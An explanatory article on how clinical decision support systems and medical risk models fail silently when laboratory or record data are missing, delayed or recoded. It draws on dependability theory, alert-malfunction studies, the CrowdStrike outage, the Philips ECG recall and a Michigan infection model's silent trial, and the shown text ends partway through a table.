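# How medical AI fails to recover and adapt when patient data are missing or late

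## What it means for clinical decision support to recover and adapt

A clinical decision support system is software that uses patient data to give clinicians alerts, risk scores or recommendations. The simplest follow written rules, such as one that warns a doctor who orders a drug cleared by the kidneys for a patient whose kidneys are failing. Others use statistical models, fitted to the records of earlier patients, to recalculate a risk many times a day for everyone on a ward, such as the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The newest use large language models, which read and write free text.

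Clinical decision support systems depend on data that hospitals collect mainly for other purposes. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists bedside work, national benchmarking and billing among those purposes, and warns that the resulting record never matches the patient's true state exactly. Some values are missing, out of date or late. Hospitals and vendors tend to judge a system by its operating range, meaning limits on measures such as uptime, response time and average accuracy. A system can stay within all of these limits while a data feed is broken and the system's output is wrong for the patients whose data are missing.

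When patient data are missing or late, error recovery and adaptation both matter. Error recovery means detecting a wrong state and returning to a correct or safe one. Adaptation means changing behaviour to suit the data now available. Both affect a system's dependability, which is how far reliance on its service is justified, including when something goes wrong.

### The path of one blood test

Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A rising level is a sign of kidney trouble, so creatinine is a natural input for a score that predicts deterioration. A nurse draws the blood, an analyser in the laboratory measures the creatinine, and the laboratory's computer system stores the result. An interface, which is software that passes messages between computer systems, then sends the result to the hospital's electronic health record, where it becomes a row in a database.

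Albu and colleagues describe the remaining steps. An event, such as a new laboratory result, or a schedule triggers a request for a prediction. Software retrieves the patient's values from the database, typically with the same queries that produced the training data, and sends them to a separate prediction service. The usual format for this exchange is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for passing health records between programs. The service prepares the data, runs the model and returns a score, which the record software shows as an alert or a flag on the patient's chart.

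A result can be lost at any of these handovers. At a Canadian community hospital, the reference laboratory faxed its reports on lung cancer samples, and staff then scanned them into the record by hand. *Biomarker Turnaround Times and Impact on Treatment Decisions* found no report in the local record for 39 of 123 patients. Those were specialised tumour tests, and creatinine results are normally sent electronically, so that proportion doesn't apply to them. But electronic routes lose results too. Albu and colleagues mention failed merges of patient files, which leave two systems in the same hospital with inconsistent records of the same person. If a creatinine result ends up in the wrong file, the score won't receive it even though it is in the database.

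Delay is more common. In the emergency departments examined in *Data quality assessment in emergency medical services*, laboratory results appeared in the computer a mean of 118 minutes after the order was entered, with a standard deviation of 66 minutes. *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* reported a lag of only about three minutes between a clinician's entry in the record and a live model's use of it. If those settings are at all typical, most routine delay occurs before the data enter the record.

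Test results can be duplicated or arrive out of order. Suppose the interface sends a creatinine result, receives no acknowledgement, and sends it again. If the database keeps both copies, a model that uses the number of recent tests as an input will count two tests when there was only one. Or suppose the message queue stalls, and the result of the 06:00 sample reaches the record after the result of the noon sample. A program that treats the last message received as the latest value will then replace the noon result with the 06:00 result.

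### Three timestamps and the age of a value

Each result therefore has at least three times: collection time, when the blood was drawn; result time, when the laboratory finished the measurement; and arrival time, when the value became available to the system that computes the score. Data age is the time since collection. A score computed at time $t$ from a sample collected at time $t_c$ uses a value of age $t - t_c$, however recently the value arrived or the software refreshed the score. A late input is one that arrives after the system needed it. A missing input is one that the system expects but does not have when it computes its output.

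In a hypothetical example, a patient's creatinine is 80 micromoles per litre at 06:00 on Monday and 160 at 06:00 on Tuesday. The laboratory has Tuesday's result at 07:10, but a stuck interface keeps it from reaching the software until 11:00. At 10:00 the software recomputes the score from Monday's 80 and displays it with a 10:00 timestamp, although the creatinine value is 28 hours old.

*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* describes a model at Amsterdam University Medical Centers that predicted the results of blood cultures, tests for bacteria in the blood. Once the model had at least 20% of the vital signs and 20% of the laboratory values it was built to use, it returned a new probability every 20 minutes. A probability a few minutes old could therefore be based on laboratory values that were hours old, or on very few of them.

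The choice of timestamp also matters when developers build a model. *COVID-19 Mortality Prediction From Deep Learning* used collection time, describing it as the most biologically accurate way to lay out a patient's history, and noted that other studies do the same. A creatinine sample collected at 06:00 therefore appears in the training data as a result available at 06:00, although nobody on the ward has that result for at least another hour. The developers saw two ways to handle a delayed test: wait for the result, which delays the prediction, or treat it as missing, which biases the prediction. They thought delays of 48 hours were possible during a pandemic, so they emphasized the model's performance using only data from the day of the first positive test.

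Software also can't always rely on timestamps. *Turnaround Time of Laboratory Investigations and Factors Responsible for Delays* examined biochemistry records from a teaching hospital in eastern India. Of the 463,506 records retrieved, only 178,596 (38.5%) were usable. Most of the rest were excluded because their recorded times gave negative intervals, with a later step stamped before an earlier one. The laboratory had done these tests, but a program that sorted the records by timestamp could put the steps in the wrong order.

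Whether a result is late also depends on who is waiting for it. *Decreasing the Lag Between Result Availability and Decision-Making in the Emergency Department* left bedside tests out of its analysis because the nurse who runs the test tells the doctor the result directly, before anyone enters it in the record. Until then, a score calculated from the record does not include a result the doctor already knows.

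### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three computer engineering terms that describe how a broken feed turns into a missed alert. A failure is an event in which the service that users receive deviates from correct service. In the example, the failure is a missed alert, which occurs if the score stays below its alert threshold when the true creatinine value would have pushed it over. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, here Monday's 80 stored as the current creatinine. A fault is the adjudged or hypothesised cause of an error, here the stuck interface.

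The labels depend on where one draws the boundary of the system, so a laboratory, an interface team and a software vendor can correctly describe the same incident in different ways. For the team that runs the interface, the stuck queue is a failure with an earlier cause, perhaps a full disk. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, the failure of one component appears as an external fault to any component that depends on it.

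Many errors never cause a failure. If the queue clears at 09:55 and the program runs at 10:00, Tuesday's value replaces Monday's in time and no harm results. Other errors persist without any message or signal to indicate them, and Avižienis and colleagues call these latent. They also count silence, the delivery of no service, as a kind of failure. But silence is the correct output of an alerting system most of the time, since most patients at most moments are not deteriorating. A nurse looking at a quiet screen cannot tell correct silence from failure unless the system signals the loss of its data some other way.

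### Rollback, rollforward and compensation

*Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (2001), an earlier report by three of the same authors, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, describes three ways to remove an error. Rollback returns the system to a saved state from before the error was detected. Rollforward takes it to a new state that has no detected errors. Compensation can be used when the erroneous state contains enough redundancy for the system to eliminate the error.

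Rollback works better for databases than for patients, because restoring an earlier record does not return the patient to an earlier condition. If a faulty message batch corrupts the record at 09:00, engineers can restore the 08:00 copy and replay the good messages. Without the replay, the software still has old values stored as current ones.

For a risk score, rollforward could mean withdrawing the number, showing staff that it is unavailable because the laboratory feed is down, and prompting them to rely on bedside observations until the feed returns. This is a degraded mode, a defined and reduced way of working that a system enters when its inputs fail.

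The software can compensate for a missing result only if a second source has the same information. If it can query the laboratory's own system when the interface sends nothing, or if a bedside analyser measured creatinine from the same sample, it can recover Tuesday's creatinine of 160 and calculate the score correctly.

When an input is missing, most clinical models impute it, meaning they fill it with an estimated or assumed value, such as the average over all patients, a normal value, or the patient's own last measurement. The score comes out on time, and the gap is no longer visible. This only superficially resembles compensation, which recovers the right value from redundant information. A population average contains no information about how this patient's kidneys functioned overnight. The last measurement contains some, but less with every hour that passes. The harm each method does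 in practice varies with the score and the patient.

The second difference concerns detection. A system can apply compensation all the time, without first detecting an error. Avižienis and colleagues call this masking and warn that it can hide a progressive and eventually fatal loss of redundancy, so they advise pairing it with error detection. Imputation code is usually a form of masking, since it fills every blank regardless of the cause. The same code that sensibly handles a test nobody ordered will therefore also hide the failure of a laboratory feed. The filled-in value will pass any plausibility check, because whoever wrote the code chose it to be plausible.

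Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety*, trained a model to predict complications of type 2 diabetes. Their data had more than 42,000 rows, but typically over half the values for each variable were missing. They needed imputation to train the model, and they treated it as a risk in its own right because it can introduce bias. They add that a blank may mean something clinically or may only reflect how a clinic keeps its records, and that it is hard to tell which without guidance. Simple checks catch a negative body mass index but miss a wrong value that is believable.

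They were writing about training data, but the point about blanks matters even more in live use. Which tests a patient has depends heavily on the patient's condition, so a model can learn that a missing creatinine result often means that no doctor was worried. Researchers call this informative missingness. During a data fault, a result may be missing because it is stuck in a queue, even though a worried doctor ordered the test. The model then treats the patient as one whose doctor was not worried. A model trained on imputed values may still perform well when live gaps are filled the same way, as long as those gaps arise for the same reasons as the gaps in the training data, but a data fault changes those reasons.

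### Adapting to a patient and adapting to a change

In *A Comprehensive Technological Survey on the Dependable Self-Management CPS*, Zhou, Zuo and colleagues (2019) write about computer systems that control physical equipment. They distinguish adaptation to the outside world from self-healing, in which the system repairs its own workings, and note that the two can interfere with each other. They also say a dependable system should recover from transient faults and isolate and tolerate permanent ones. For clinical software, the distinction between transient and permanent faults is more useful than the one between adaptation and self-healing.

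In the first sense, a system adapts by revising its output for one patient as data come and go. When Tuesday's creatinine arrives at 11:00, the software should recompute the score and alert at once if it crosses the threshold. It should file the value under 06:00, when the nurse drew the blood. If the result of a 09:00 sample has already arrived by another route, the software should keep that result as the latest and place the 06:00 value before it in the history. A system that gets this wrong stays wrong after the feed has recovered, possibly until the next blood draw. If no new value arrives, the system should at some point stop treating the old one as current.

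The second sense concerns a lasting change in a data source. For example, the laboratory may buy a new analyser that reports in different units or give creatinine a new code that the score's query does not include, or a ward may start taking blood every second day. Waiting will not restore the old data, so someone has to map the new code, refit the model or move the threshold. Avižienis and colleagues would call this maintenance, which, unlike fault tolerance, requires an agent from outside the system.

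Confusing the two senses causes problems in both directions. Software that treats a retired laboratory code for creatinine as a temporary gap will impute the value for every patient indefinitely. Engineers who mistake a week of bad data for a permanent change, and refit the model to it, build the fault into the model. Avižienis and colleagues offer a crude test based on recurrence. An error that returns after the system has handled it suggests that the fault is not intermittent. The test works only if someone detected the error the first time.

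### Staying in range while failing

Sensitivity is the share of real deteriorations for which a system raises an alert. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that a hospital requires sensitivity of at least 75%. The system reaches 80% when its data are current and 20% during data faults, and 3% of all deteriorations happen during faults. Overall sensitivity is then

$$0.97 \times 80\% + 0.03 \times 20\% = 78.2\%,$$

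which passes. Per 1,000 deteriorations the same invented figures look like this:

| | Deteriorations | Alerts raised | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current data | 970 | 776 | 194 |
| During data faults | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| All | 1,000 | 782 | 218 |

The system caught six of the 30 patients in the middle row, but with current data it would have caught 24. This loss does not push the system below the hospital's minimum for overall sensitivity. Even if it had missed all 30, overall sensitivity would be 77.6%, which still passes. A system that misses every deterioration during faults falls below the minimum only when more than 6.25% of deteriorations happen during them. Uptime and response time look normal throughout, because the software answers every request and fills in missing values almost instantly.

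Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what the system is for rather than by its written specification. A service can therefore meet its specification and still fail its users, in which case the specification is itself at fault. They also ask that a dependability specification state how often and how severely the system may fail for named classes of faults. A single minimum performance level, averaged over good and bad hours, doesn't meet that requirement.

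A hospital can report sensitivity during faults separately, but the estimate will be imprecise if there are few cases. Six alerts in 30 cases is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from roughly 10% to 40%. In this example, even 40% is far below 80%, so the hospital would still learn what it needed to. Identifying the fault hours is harder, because a hospital that has not detected a fault will count those hours as normal.

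### When all the data go at once

The largest recent demonstration of sudden data loss in hospitals began on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software. Windows computers that installed it crashed, and someone had to go to each affected machine to repair it. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning the public internet addresses of American hospitals to spot ransomware attacks. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports that they detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals for which they had data, or 34%. They classed 239 of the 1,098 affected services as patient-facing, including imaging platforms, fetal monitoring systems and staff portals for viewing patient records.

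They also probed the hospitals' FHIR connection points and found 128 outages on July 19, compared with about six on an ordinary day in the two weeks before. Half of the affected organisations were back within about five hours, but in the address scans, 7.8% of disruptions lasted more than 48 hours.

Tully and colleagues acknowledge the limits of measuring from outside the hospitals. A connection point that does not respond strongly suggests that staff could not use the record behind it, but a hospital may have had an internal workaround, and the scans ran only every two and a half to three hours. Nearly all the data come from users of one record system, Epic. The study did not measure harm to patients or observe any risk score directly. They think it likely that physicians lost decision support along with the record, which seems right, but the study did not count those losses.

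A score can still be wrong after its data connection is restored. During such an outage, clinicians record observations on paper. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* recounts how the Boston-area health system rushed to update its electronic records afterward. Every observation entered in that rush arrived hours after it was collected. Software that orders values by arrival time would treat them all as new.

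ECRI (2026), a nonprofit patient safety organisation that ranks technology hazards every year, put unpreparedness for a "digital darkness" event second on its list for 2026, behind the misuse of AI chatbots. Digital darkness is a sudden loss of access to electronic systems and patient information. According to HealthLeaders, the hazard was not on the previous year's list. But ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* explains that the order reflects its experts' judgment about what needs attention now, and that the hazards are not necessarily the most frequent or severe.

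ECRI's *When Healthcare Systems Go Dark* advises hospitals to rehearse partial system failures as well as long outages. Partial failures are harder to notice. In a full outage, staff can see that the system is down and switch to paper, but if only the laboratory interface fails, the screens keep working and the score keeps refreshing with an out-of-date creatinine result.

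## Hospital alerts that stopped firing unnoticed

A partial failure can last for years if its only effect is that some alerts never appear. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, an alert about thyroid tests for patients on a heart drug was broken from November 2009 until February 2013. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated this and three other malfunctions in the outpatient record system, which the hospital had developed in-house. All four affected rules written by hand, with no machine learning.

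### The amiodarone alert

Amiodarone treats abnormal heart rhythms. It often makes the thyroid gland underactive and sometimes makes it overactive, so the hospital wanted patients on the drug to have a yearly blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). The alert suggested ordering the test when three conditions were all true:

1. The patient's medication list contained amiodarone, which the record system stored as drug code 40.
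2. The patient had been on it for at least a year.
3. The record contained no TSH result from the past year.

In November 2009 a change in another system gave amiodarone a new code, 7099, but nobody updated the rule, which still checked for 40. For patients who started the drug after that, the rule's first condition was false, so no alert appeared. Software typically reports an error when it cannot carry out an instruction, for example when a database does not respond. Here the program ran normally: it compared 7099 with 40, correctly found that they differ, and issued neither an alert nor an error message, as it would for a patient taking only aspirin. The fault was changing the code without updating the rule, the error was treating patients on amiodarone as if they were not taking it, and the failure was the missing alert.

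The failure also began gradually. The alert still worked for patients already on amiodarone, who kept code 40 in their records. Patients with the new code did not qualify for an alert until they had been on the drug for a year, so the fault had no effect for the first year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with code 40 stopped the drug and new patients started it.

To estimate how many alerts were lost, Wright and colleagues fitted a linear model to the daily number of alerts outside the faulty period, allowing for growth over time and for quieter weekends. The model predicted 33,293 alerts during the fault, but the system produced 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774, or 29%. The number of patients affected is probably smaller, since the same alert can fire several times for one patient.

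Wright found the fault by accident after 39 months, while demonstrating the record system for a comparison of decision support across vendors. He picked this alert as his example, and it failed to appear for several test patients whose records showed over a year of amiodarone and no TSH test. The team traced the problem to the code, and the next day the rule accepted both 40 and 7099.

When an alert doesn't fire, doctors can still order the test themselves, but they often don't. In *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice*, 17.3% of 1,306 patients who started long-term amiodarone had no recorded thyroid test in 18 months. Among those tested, 18.1% developed an underactive thyroid and 7.3% an overactive one.

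### Missing alerts and false alerts

After this discovery, Wright and colleagues graphed the firing rates of all 201 active alerts in the system. The one that stood out suggested a blood lead test for children aged 23 to 29 months who had not had one in the previous six months. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children. The alert had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and then resumed in 2011, while similar alerts for children of other ages kept working.

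Staff were supposed to log every edit by hand, but their log showed no change to this rule since 2006. An automatic audit log showed that someone had edited the rule, but a logging bug made it impossible to reconstruct the sequence of edits, so the investigators had to restore old backup tapes. The tapes showed that the rule had two extra conditions, one on the child's gender and one on smoking status, with no value to match for either. In practice, an empty condition always came out false, which blocked the alert. Whoever added the conditions had probably meant to edit a different rule. Someone later removed them, also without recording the change, so the alert started working again with no documentation that it had failed.

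The other two malfunctions produced too many alerts. In one, a software upgrade included a code cleanup that should have had no effect, but it set off alerts throughout the system. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with suggestions for mammograms and Pap smears. In the other, an alert recommended aspirin or another antiplatelet drug for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. The alert relied on an external service to identify antiplatelet drugs. After a server restart, a database problem caused the service to return no such drugs, so the alert fired for every patient with the disease, including those already on aspirin.

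| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSH test on amiodarone | New drug code | 39 months | 9,774 missing | Chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test at age two | Stray conditions in the rule | 850 days | 176,708 missing | Graph of firing rates |
| All alerts | Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra | Users, at once |
| Antiplatelet drug | External service | 19 days | 69,592 extra | Users, almost at once |

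When data are lost, a rule that requires something to be present, such as amiodarone, fails to fire, while a rule that requires something to be absent, such as an antiplatelet drug, fires wrongly. The amiodarone rule requires the drug to be present and a TSH test to be absent, so a new code for the test would have caused false alerts, whereas the new code for the drug silenced alerts. At another hospital, the laboratory changed its code for the test from "TSH" to "TSH3", and an alert began calling for tests that patients had just had.

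### Why a learned model has the same weakness

A statistical model that reads the same codes would be no safer. Before such a model runs, another program turns the medication list into numbers, for example 1 if code 40 is present and 0 if not. A person has to write that program or specify the codes it accepts. After the code changed to 7099, every new amiodarone patient would get a 0.

Suppose a model estimates a hypothetical patient's risk of thyroid disease at 18%, and amiodarone contributes 1.5 to the log-odds, the scale on which a logistic regression adds up its inputs. Without that contribution, the log-odds fall from −1.5 to −3.0 and the estimated risk falls to about 5%. If the alert threshold is 10%, no alert fires for this patient. The fault may be even harder to notice than one in a rule, because the model still returns a plausible score for everyone and other patients still cross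 the threshold. Refitting the model wouldn't help unless someone also added the new code to the input program.

Smaller changes in record-keeping than a new code can also shift a learned model's output. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined models for acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals. At one hospital, alert rates rose gradually over the years, probably because staff were recording more observations per patient. The frequency of the three conditions stayed similar, and so did the AUROC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the rise in alerts.

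### How common such malfunctions are

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had seen at least one malfunction at their organisation, and 19 (66%) saw them at least once a year. Eighteen blamed some malfunctions on changes to codes or data fields, and 18 blamed some on upgrades to the record software. None was totally confident that existing checks would catch every malfunction before it reached users.

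The percentages are weak evidence of how often malfunctions occur. The invitation went to a professional mailing list, and people whose alerts had failed had more reason to respond. Wright and colleagues call the sample nonrepresentative. But the survey shows that the problem was not limited to one hospital with home-made software, since nearly all the list's recent contributors whose systems the researchers checked used commercial record systems.

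*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), a later and larger collection, classified 68 cases from 14 American sites by cause, how they were discovered, when they began and how they affected the alert. Errors in building a rule caused 14 cases and errors in design caused 11. Ten came from a new code or term that nobody had added to the rule, and six from new values, such as "specimen hemolyzed" (damaged blood cells) where a rule required a potassium number. Just over half of the rules had never worked properly in live use, and the other 31 had worked and then broken, often long before anyone noticed.

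Users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions, and reviews of firing data revealed 17. In 33 cases the alert fired when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to fire when it should have. These counts probably understate the share of silent failures, because users are much more likely to notice and report a wrong alert than a missing one. In one hospital, an external tool that advised on imaging orders stopped returning results for four days, and the alert went from more than 1,000 firings a day to zero. The hospital received no complaints, and automated monitoring caught the failure.

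### Monitoring the firing rate

*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) examined five years of firing history for 226 alerts at Oregon Health & Science University, a 576-bed hospital in Portland. The hospital used a commercial record system from Epic. One reviewer looked at a graph of each alert and picked out 21 that seemed abnormal. Investigation confirmed four malfunctions, none of which analysts or users had previously noticed. Eight of the other alerts had legitimate explanations, and nine remained unexplained, partly because edits to a rule overwrote its earlier version.

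The researchers also tried statistical process control, a way of telling ordinary variation in a process from a real change. They used a c-chart, which plots counts per week or month against their average. If alerts fire independently at a steady average rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For an average count of $\bar{c}$, the usual control limits are

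$$\bar{c} \pm 3\sqrt{\bar{c}}.$$

One of the four broken alerts directed doctors who ordered enoxaparin, a blood thinner, to a standard set of orders. It had fired 60 to 100 times a month for several years. In mid-2015, routine maintenance of the drug list let doctors select the real enoxaparin entry instead of the dummy entry that triggered the alert, and firings fell below ten a month. With an average of 80, the standard deviation is 8.9 and the limits are about 53 and 107, so the new count was far below the lower limit.

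The first of four tests flagged any count more than three standard deviations from the average. The second flagged two out of three consecutive counts that were more than two standard deviations from the average on the same side. The third flagged eight consecutive counts on one side of the average, and the fourth flagged six or more counts that rose or fell steadily.

The enoxaparin alert failed the second and third tests but not the first, probably because the researchers calculated one average and one pair of limits from the whole history, including the faulty months. They did this because they did not know in advance when a fault would begin. If they also measured the standard deviation from the data, a large drop would have widened the limits meant to detect it. For example, if an alert averaged 80 firings a month over 54 normal months, with a standard deviation of 10, and then fired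 eight times a month for six faulty months, the overall average would be 72.8 and the standard deviation about 23.6. The lower limit would then be 2, so eight firings a month would pass the first test but fail the second. A hospital monitoring its alerts live can avoid this by setting the limits from a period in which it has checked that the alert works.

Only 154 of the 226 alerts had a history stable enough for a chart. The charts flagged 18 of the 19 chartable alerts that the reviewer had picked out by eye, along with 44 that the reviewer had considered normal. Kassakian and colleagues report this as a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 29%, but the standard of comparison was the reviewer's judgment. Nobody checked whether the alerts that looked normal were working. Of the four confirmed malfunctions, the charts flagged three:

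- The enoxaparin alert, after the change to the drug list.
- An alert about missing height measurements, which cancer doctors need for calculating chemotherapy doses. It stopped when the clinic it was assigned to ceased to exist in the record system.
- An antiplatelet alert that at least doubled its firing rate on the day someone edited its rule, for reasons nobody could explain.

The charts did not work for the fourth alert, for flu vaccination, which staff had to switch on each season. In two seasons, the responsible analyst was on leave and nobody switched it on.

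Rare alerts are harder to monitor. If an alert fires four times a month on average, the lower limit is $4 - 3 \times 2 = -2$. Since a count cannot fall below zero, the alert could stop completely without failing the first test. The same is true of any alert that averages nine or fewer firings per counting period. The third test would eventually detect the stoppage, but only after eight months if the hospital counts monthly. At Portland, the charts missed one anomaly, a single unusual count in a low-volume alert about urinary catheters, because it stayed within the limits. Some rare alerts warn of rare but dangerous situations, so they still need checking. A hospital can test them with an invented patient who should trigger the alert, much as Wright did by accident.

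More elaborate statistics can help detect some malfunctions. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* reports that all six methods evaluated by Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* could identify known malfunctions. But no analysis of firing rates could have found the amiodarone fault in its first year, because the firing rate had not yet changed. Monitoring the inputs could have found it, since new prescriptions under code 40 presumably stopped as soon as code 7099 replaced it, and a count of them would have dropped to zero. Two of the 68 cases in the 2018 collection were discovered this way. In one, an analyst noticed a sudden dip in prescriptions for one brand of the epilepsy drug carbamazepine. Doctors had switched to a new brand, which the rule for monitoring carbamazepine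 levels did not include.

### Heart recordings that never reached a reviewer

A similar lapse in alerts affected a national heart-monitoring service run by Philips and its subsidiary Braemar. Patients wear a device at home that records an electrocardiogram (ECG), the electrical trace of the heartbeat. Philips's Monitoring Service Application processes the recordings and sends events to cardiology technicians for review, and the service reports to the doctor who ordered the monitoring. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update* (2025) noted that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a correction to the software on January 13, 2025. The FDA classified the correction as a Class I recall, its most serious category.

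According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), some ECG events received between July 2022 and July 2024 never reached a technician because a step called Secondary Analysis was off. The FDA attributes this to "use error", a finding it can revise until the recall closes. Philips (2025) calls it a software configuration issue. The two descriptions are compatible, but neither explains who turned the step off or why nobody noticed for two years.

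Automated analysis had detected at least some of the missed events, but those detections did not reach a person. The FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* lists algorithm-identified episodes of atrial fibrillation, ventricular tachycardia (a dangerously fast rhythm) and heart block among the events that should have been sent to the ordering doctor but were not. Doctors could still receive reports with some events missing, so a report that didn't mention ventricular tachycardia could mean either that it had not occurred or that no technician had seen it.

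The FDA knew of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the problem. These reports do not prove that the missing events caused the harm, and they may not include every patient harmed. The service was not intended for patients with potentially life-threatening rhythms who needed hospital monitoring, but the FDA warned that undetected arrhythmias could lead to death.

### Tracing the patients

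Restoring an alert does not identify the patients it missed while it was silent. Wright and colleagues estimated the number of missing alerts but not the number of untested patients, and they do not report trying to find those patients. The repaired amiodarone rule would identify some of them, because it would fire for anyone still on the drug without a recent TSH test, but it could not reach patients who had stopped amiodarone or left the hospital's care. Most of the children affected by the lead-test fault were probably older than 29 months when that alert resumed. The alerts for three- and four-year-olds still worked and could prompt a later test, but by then the children might have been exposed to lead for longer.

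The records needed for a search probably existed. For amiodarone, the hospital could have listed everyone with code 7099 for at least a year and checked the dates of their TSH tests. The 2018 collection doesn't show how often hospitals run such searches. The researchers considered classifying malfunctions by clinical impact but had too little data.

Philips had kept the ECG data and set up a website where each practice could see a list of its affected patients and choose to have recordings reprocessed for all, some or none of them. The FDA now says Philips wrote to the affected customers on December 18, 2024, although MedTech Dive, also citing the FDA's database, earlier gave November 20 as the start of the recall. The database lists about 130,000 units and 41,282 customers for a single copy of the software. The units are presumably patients or prescriptions, although Philips's public statement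 refers only to a "limited number" of prescriptions.

This arrangement left the final step to the doctors. Philips told them it would not contact patients, and that even newly found urgent events would appear only in the reprocessed report, without the usual urgent notification. If a practice did not log on, or chose not to have any patient's data reprocessed, its patients might never learn that their monitoring had been incomplete.

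## An infection risk model whose live data differed from its test data

The alerts in Boston and Portland mostly broke when someone changed a code, a rule or a drug list. A statistical model can have the wrong inputs from its first day of use, because developers usually build and test it on a different copy of the data. Many hospitals keep a research warehouse, a database of reorganised patient records that researchers can query without slowing the system clinicians use. Staff have often had months to complete and correct a record before a developer reads it there, but a live model has to use whatever the record contains that day.

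In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Ötles, Oh and colleagues measured the effect of this difference at University of Michigan Health, a hospital system with over 1,000 beds. Every day, their model estimates each adult inpatient's risk of testing positive later in the stay for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea and spreads in hospitals. The model is a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the patient has received a certain drug or stayed on a certain ward. The team trained it on 175,934 hospital stays between 2013 and 2017, of which 1,589 involved a *C. difficile* infection acquired in hospital.

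From July 10, 2020 to June 30, 2021, the team ran the model on live data from 26,864 stays without showing clinical staff the scores. This design, called a silent trial, prevents wrong scores from misleading staff. It also makes the model's accuracy easier to measure, because staff who saw a correct warning might prevent the infection, and the prediction would then look wrong.

### Two routes from the record to the model

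Data reached the Michigan warehouse in two steps. Software copied most of the health record into a reporting database each night, and a second transfer moved the data into the warehouse at varying times. Together, the two steps typically took between a day and a week, which is too slow for a daily score.

The team therefore built a second route that brought current medications, vital signs and ward locations into new database tables in under eight hours. Eight hours is the length of a nursing shift, and staff should take no longer than that to enter non-urgent information. Laboratory results and admissions reached both routes through the same interfaces, and details of earlier hospital stays still came largely from the warehouse. Both routes then used the same steps to turn the data into the model's inputs.

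The team compared the live year with a retrospective test, meaning one on stored data, from the same months of 2019–20. AUROC was 0.778 in the retrospective test and 0.767 live. The other measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted risk for patient $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient became infected and 0 if not. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the sum if they stay well and 0.49 if they become infected. A perfect Brier score is 0. Unlike AUROC, which depends only on the order of the predicted risks, the Brier score gets worse if every patient's predicted risk is too high. The model's Brier score rose from 0.163 to 0.189.

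### Separating changed patients from changed data

The live test covered a later year, with different patients and, because of the pandemic, different care. Ötles and colleagues call the effect of these changes temporal shift. The data also reached the model by a different route, and they call the effect of that change infrastructure shift.

To separate them, the team waited until the live year was over and then extracted the same patients' data again, this time from the warehouse. That gave them three datasets:

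| Data | AUROC (95% interval) | Brier score (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019–20, warehouse | 0.778 (0.744–0.815) | 0.163 (0.161–0.165) |
| 2020–21, warehouse | 0.783 (0.755–0.815) | 0.186 (0.184–0.188) |
| 2020–21, live | 0.767 (0.737–0.801) | 0.189 (0.186–0.191) |

The top two rows use the same route in different years, so the difference between them estimates temporal shift. The bottom two use the same patients and different routes, so the difference between them estimates infrastructure shift. For AUROC, the two parts add up to the whole gap:

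$$\underbrace{(0.778 - 0.783)}_{\text{temporal: } -0.005} + \underbrace{(0.783 - 0.767)}_{\text{infrastructure: } 0.016} = 0.011$$

With warehouse data, the model ranked patients slightly better in the later year than in the earlier one. Switching to the live data route more than cancelled that gain, so Ötles and colleagues attribute the performance gap mainly to infrastructure. That conclusion holds for ranking patients but not for the accuracy of the predicted risks. The Brier score, which measures error in those risks, rose by 0.026, of which the change of year accounts for 0.023 and the change of route for only 0.003.

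The split is also imprecise because the team changed how they identified inpatients. For 2019–20, they used a class code in the record. That code can change during and after a stay, so for the live year they used the hospital's census of occupied beds. The re-extraction covered the same patients as the live data, so the calculation counts any effect of this switch as temporal shift, although it is really a change in data access.

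### Which inputs differed

The team compared every input for every patient on every day of the live year. Of the 8,070 inputs, 6,178 (77%) differed between the two routes at least once, and 1,612 (20%) differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Many of these inputs hardly affect the score, so the team also replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the warehouse version and recalculated AUROC. They did this for July 10 to December 21, when the live AUROC was 0.769.

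| Inputs replaced with warehouse values | AUROC | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medications in the previous 90 days | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Medications in the current stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
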